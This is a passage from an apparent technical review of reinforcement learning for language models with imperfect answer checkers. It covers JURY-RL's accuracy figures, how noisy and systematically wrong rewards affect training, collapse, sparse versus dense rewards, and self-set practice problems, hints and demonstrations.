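Lean accepts only valid proofs, but a valid proof of a mistranslated problem can still support a wrong answer. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers JURY-RL accepted were correct, and it accepted 88.0% of the correct answers. A language model judge accepted 96.1% of the correct answers, but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were correct.

With any imperfect checker, a weaker starting model lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct. If half of the proposed answers were correct, the figures for JURY-RL would mean that its checker accepted about 16% of the wrong ones. If a weaker model got a tenth of its proposed answers right, only about 38% of the answers accepted by the same checker would be correct.

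Training can still work despite such errors if they are scattered at random, because no single wrong answer is rewarded consistently. Suppose a checker accepts each correct response with probability 0.88 and each wrong one with probability 0.16. Many of the accepted responses may be wrong, but correct responses still receive a higher reward on average. The exact update with β = 1 raises the odds of a correct response by a factor of about 2.05 per round, compared with 2.72 for a perfect checker.

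Repeated errors are more dangerous. If a faulty translation makes 398 provable every time, that wrong answer gets a higher average reward than a correct answer accepted 88% of the time, so training reinforces it. If the model produces 398 twice as often as the correct answer, 408, and the checker accepts both, two-thirds of the accepted responses are wrong, and extra attempts do not change that proportion.

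Rahman and colleagues replaced true labels with a model's own common mistakes. Qwen deteriorated on graph problems once half the labels were wrong, but on mathematics and science it held up until a much larger share were wrong. Llama's training reward on mathematics rose almost as fast with badly corrupted labels as with clean ones, so the rising reward did not reveal that the labels were bad.

### Whether a checker prevents collapse

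A perfect right-or-wrong check rules out the kind of collapse that self-rewards cause, because the reward on the training questions is then the same as accuracy and cannot keep rising while accuracy falls. Even the imperfect checks in JURY-RL seem to have helped. Accuracy on 5,000 held-out problems rose steadily with JURY-RL, but it rose early and then collapsed when the reward was entropy or self-certainty.

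Even with a checker, updates on questions where it finds a correct response can lower the chance of success on questions where it has never found one. A right-or-wrong reward also does nothing to preserve the rarer derivations when several are valid. A derivation that makes up 1% of the accepted responses is missing from a random set of 100 of them about 37% of the time. If each new model trained only on the latest accepted responses, valid methods would disappear by chance, much as rare outputs do in generational model collapse.

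Variety also depends on how a method handles answers the checker does not accept. In these cases, JURY-RL uses a fallback rule that gives minority answers some support. On five mathematics benchmarks, it had a higher pass@k than training on true labels for all three models, for instance 59.4% against 55.4% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The run-to-run variation in these experiments makes a gap of this size uncertain too.

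### When no attempt succeeds

If every response fails, a right-or-wrong reward is the same for all of them, so the model has nothing to learn from. The first step is to check whether the model really cannot solve the problem. Rahman and colleagues excluded questions on which 16 responses were all wrong, but a model with a 5% success rate would fail all 16 about 44% of the time. Many questions that seem impossible just need more attempts. On some graph problems, though, the smaller models solved so little that Rahman and colleagues switched to versions with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

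*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) shows that the outcome depends sharply on the starting model. The experiment used fine-tuning to make a desired behaviour more or less likely, then applied reinforcement learning. A sparse reward gives credit only for complete success, while a dense reward also gives credit for partial progress.

| Training | Fine-tuned towards the behaviour | Unmodified model | Fine-tuned away from it |
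|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 26.6% | 3.92% | 0% |
| Sparse reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Dense reward | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

The unmodified model improved only slightly without partial credit but succeeded almost completely with it. Partial credit did nothing for the model that started at zero. A dense reward can help only if some responses score higher than others, and a model trained away from the behaviour may not produce even its first part.

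One way to get a signal is to practise on easier problems, which a model can write for itself. He and colleagues describe several systems that pair a model that sets problems with one that solves them. In R-Zero, the setter is rewarded most for problems on which the solver is about 50% confident. This difficulty suits learning from comparisons within a group. If the solver's true success rate is 50%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses are all right or all wrong. If it is 1%, about 92% of groups contain no correct response.

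R-Zero measures how often the solver agrees with itself. A problem on which the solver splits its answers evenly between 398 and 418 therefore looks as suitable for training as one it gets right half the time. With an outside checker, the problem setter could aim for a real success rate of one half, and the problems could get harder as the solver improves.

Practice on easier problems is useful only if the skill carries over, and there is some evidence that it can. In an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on eight graph problems with true rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21 percentage points. The model could already solve some of those problems, and part of the gain may have come from learning the answer format, so this does not show that success on easy problems helps a model solve questions it initially always got wrong.

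Hints shorten the original problem instead. In the example with 20 steps and a 50% chance of getting each one right, giving the model the first 15 steps raises its chance of finishing from one in a million to one in 32. A 95% chance of at least one success then takes about 95 attempts. Once the model finishes reliably from there, one can give it 14 steps, then 13, and so on. If success on the later steps becomes nearly certain, each stage adds only one or two uncertain steps, so the total number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to the length of the solution. Step-by-step rewards reduce the number of attempts in the same way, but hints require a correct partial solution from a source other than the failing model.

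Demonstrations give the model whole solutions. In the experiment with sparse and dense rewards, fine-tuning on demonstrations of the behaviour raised the success rate from 3.92% to 26.6% before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with the sparse reward then raised it to 85.9%, compared with 10.2% without the demonstrations. By the attempts formula, the fine-tuning reduced the attempts needed to find a first success from about 75 to about ten.

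For harder reasoning, the demonstrations have to show how to reach the answer. Fine-tuning on written reasoning, which made majority-vote training work for Llama-3.2-3B, also helped when Rahman and colleagues trained the model on only eight problems with true labels. When 70% of the labels were wrong, this fine-tuning produced no meaningful improvement unless the model had first been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning did not help the base model in either case if it lacked that mathematical training.
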